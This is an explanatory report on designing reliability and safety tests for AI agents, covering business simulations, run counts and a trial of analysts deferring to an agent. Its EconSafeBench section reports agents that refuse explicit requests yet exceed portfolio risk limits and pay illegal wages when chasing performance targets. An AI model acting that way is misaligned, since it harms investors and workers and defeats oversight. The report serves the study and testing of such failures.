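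One of their measures turns the success rate $p$ on each task into a consistency score, $(2p-1)^2$. The score is 0.64 at a success rate of 90% and 0 at 50%. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy. Estimating $p$ from only five runs also overstates the consistency of an unpredictable agent, since one with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

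Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with maximum severity, still scores 0.99. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends checking the whole run rather than just its final result.

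Evidence on how framing affects agents that analyse data is mixed. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), GLM-5.2's conclusions about a cause of disease differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that matched prior beliefs and one that opposed them. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt stated exactly which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also stated which measurements came after the exposure. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling two agents about an anti-immigration belief hardly changed their estimates. The two studies used different tasks and agents, so a designer can't assume that either result will apply to their own agent and has to test the framings that users are likely to write.

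### A year in business

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an error that it can't undo. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Each model played the year five times. Customers and suppliers followed fixed rules, so the same actions always had the same financial results, and nearly all the variation came from the agents.

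GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ending the year with an average of ¥1,431,425. Qwen3.7-Max ended its worst year with ¥6,290 and its best with ¥358,790. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, all of them from Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The other 14 models might still go bankrupt in further runs, because a model with no bankruptcies in five runs could have a true rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

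The agents seldom improved with experience. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices on repeat orders as the year went on, and for 17 of the 18, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five agents each manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a simple rule-based program for managing stock.

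### Profitable actions that break the rules

If a business simulation scores only profit, an agent that breaks a rule profitably counts as successful. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) therefore introduces EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent invests, trades, gives advice, sets wages or runs a sales platform under rules such as a minimum wage. Across eight models, the share of actions that broke the rules ranged from 8.5% (GLM-5) to 40.6% (Qwen2.5-7B), with GPT-5.4 at 10.7%.

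When the agents had only a performance goal and nobody asked them to break a rule, 10 to 30% of their actions still broke one. The difference between requested and unrequested violations was greatest for a limit on how much of a portfolio may go into one risky asset. All eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the limit, but two of them exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they were just given a target return. Both would have received a perfect score on a safety test made up of improper requests.

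In a second test, the agents worked for 30 periods with a target that became harder every ten periods. In the investment version, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. When the target did not change, these models never broke the limit, so the harder target caused the violations. When a wage target fell below the legal minimum, five models paid the illegal wage and three, including GPT-5.4, did not.

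Ling and colleagues conclude that compliance collapses suddenly instead of eroding. The collapse was sudden partly because the experiment moved the target in large steps. Even so, a test that stopped after ten periods would have found nothing wrong with any model, so designers should include at least one target that the agent can't reach within the rules.

### How many runs?

The number of runs depends on what the test has to establish. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

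$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 200 runs per side, and distinguishing 90% from 85% takes about 680. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs without a single failure. For a limit of 1%, the number is 299.

Extra rounds can't replace extra runs. If an agent settles on a bad button in round 5 and presses it for the next 95 rounds, the tester has seen one failure and not 95. But every run needs all its rounds, so the number of calls is

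$$\text{configurations} \times \text{runs} \times \text{rounds}.$$

Long simulations have few runs because each run takes many steps. A year in *E-Commerce Bench* takes 1,000 to 4,000 steps, so 200 runs of one model would take 200,000 to 800,000.

*Early warning measures* reduce the cost of testing by detecting failure before it shows up in the final score. Suffix failures provide such a warning in button tasks. In the shop simulation, a negative bank balance is a useful warning: it occurred in 17 of the 90 runs, and 10 of those ended in bankruptcy. On 66 of the 177 mornings when the account was overdrawn, the agent already had enough money in its shop wallet to cover the shortfall, so a harness that transferred it automatically might have saved some of these businesses. An early warning can justify stopping a run, but its absence doesn't prove that the rest of the run will go well, as the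 investment agents showed.

### A plan for eight configurations

Suppose a designer wants to compare two models, two prompts and two reasoning settings on a five-button task. A *factorial* test runs all $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. With 50 runs of each, the test has 400 runs, and all three comparisons use all of them: 200 runs of one model against 200 of the other, and likewise for the prompts and reasoning settings. Changing one choice at a time from a starting configuration would need only four configurations, but 200 runs of each for the same precision, or 800 in total. It would also miss cases where a prompt helps only in combination with reasoning, as happened with GPT-4's best prompt.

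To measure such a combined effect, the designer subtracts the prompt's effect when the model does not reason from its effect when it does. This difference has twice the standard error of a single comparison. If the smallest prompt effect a test can detect is 10 points, the smallest combined effect it can detect is therefore about 20 points.

| Stage | Configurations | Runs of each | Rounds | Calls |
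|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on practice tasks | 8 | 10 | 50 | 4,000 |
| Main test | 8 | 50 | 100 | 40,000 |
| Confirmation on new tasks | 1 | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Longer runs | 1 | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | | 60,000 |

The designer uses the pilot to find faults in the harness and finish the two prompts, then freezes the prompts and the definition of failure. In the main test, each configuration plays ten runs with each of five harmless rewordings, which checks sensitivity to wording without extra calls. All eight configurations face the same hidden payouts, so none benefits from easier tasks.

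The configuration that scores best on the main test probably had some luck, so it has to be tested again on tasks that nobody used for tuning or selection. If it has no failures in 60 runs, its failure rate is probably below 5%. One failure raises that limit to about 8%. The check is rougher for the longer runs, since 20 runs without a failure rule out only rates above 14%.

Published test tasks can end up in a model's training data, so the confirmation tasks should also stay private. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 secret. The tasks should be varied too, since an agent may lead only because many of them are of a kind that suits it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a statistical analysis that separates this effect from a general difference between agents.

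The cost of a test depends on how many tokens each call uses as well as on the number of calls. If reasoning adds 1,000 tokens per call at $10 per million tokens, the 20,000 reasoning calls in the main test cost $200 more than the 20,000 others. A useful report gives the cost per run and per success, counts retries and invalid answers, and shows how much the cost varies, since Rabanser and colleagues found large differences in token use between runs of the same task. Accounting for cost can also change how models rank. In the shop simulation, Claude Fable 5 made more profit per tool call than GPT-5.6 Sol (¥479 versus ¥363), although Sol made more in total. Shi and colleagues also got a different ranking when they divided returns by the cost of running the model.

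### Does human review make up for unreliability?

A reviewer who catches half of an agent's errors can raise its success rate from 90% to 95%, and its chance of eight successes in a row from 43% to 66%. This works only if the reviewer judges independently, which is hard after reading the agent's argument.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of this problem, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. The researchers asked 50 analysts to work with an AI coding agent and recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice programme. The work included four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour, and the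 agent then argued honestly for it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

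The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned positions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent that sways the choice of method can therefore influence the conclusion too.

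Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial did not measure how often reviewers catch clear errors. The researchers had also told the agent to take sides, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Experts in the subject might have resisted more. Agents still favor certain options without such instructions. In KIberblick, an agent with no assigned position chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Running it again would therefore seldom alert a reviewer to the alternatives, and many analysts who used it could reach the same conclusion without judging the question independently.

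Working with an agent may still improve the analysis. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the rate of serious flaws in method or code at 55% without AI and 6% with it. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the coin flips determined the agent's position, not who had an agent.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option, but the trial tested neither remedy. A reviewer can also write down a choice before seeing the agent's. For numerical rules, ordinary code in the harness is a better safeguard than a reviewer, because it can check every trade against the investment limit and every wage against the legal minimum, and block any violation before it takes effect.
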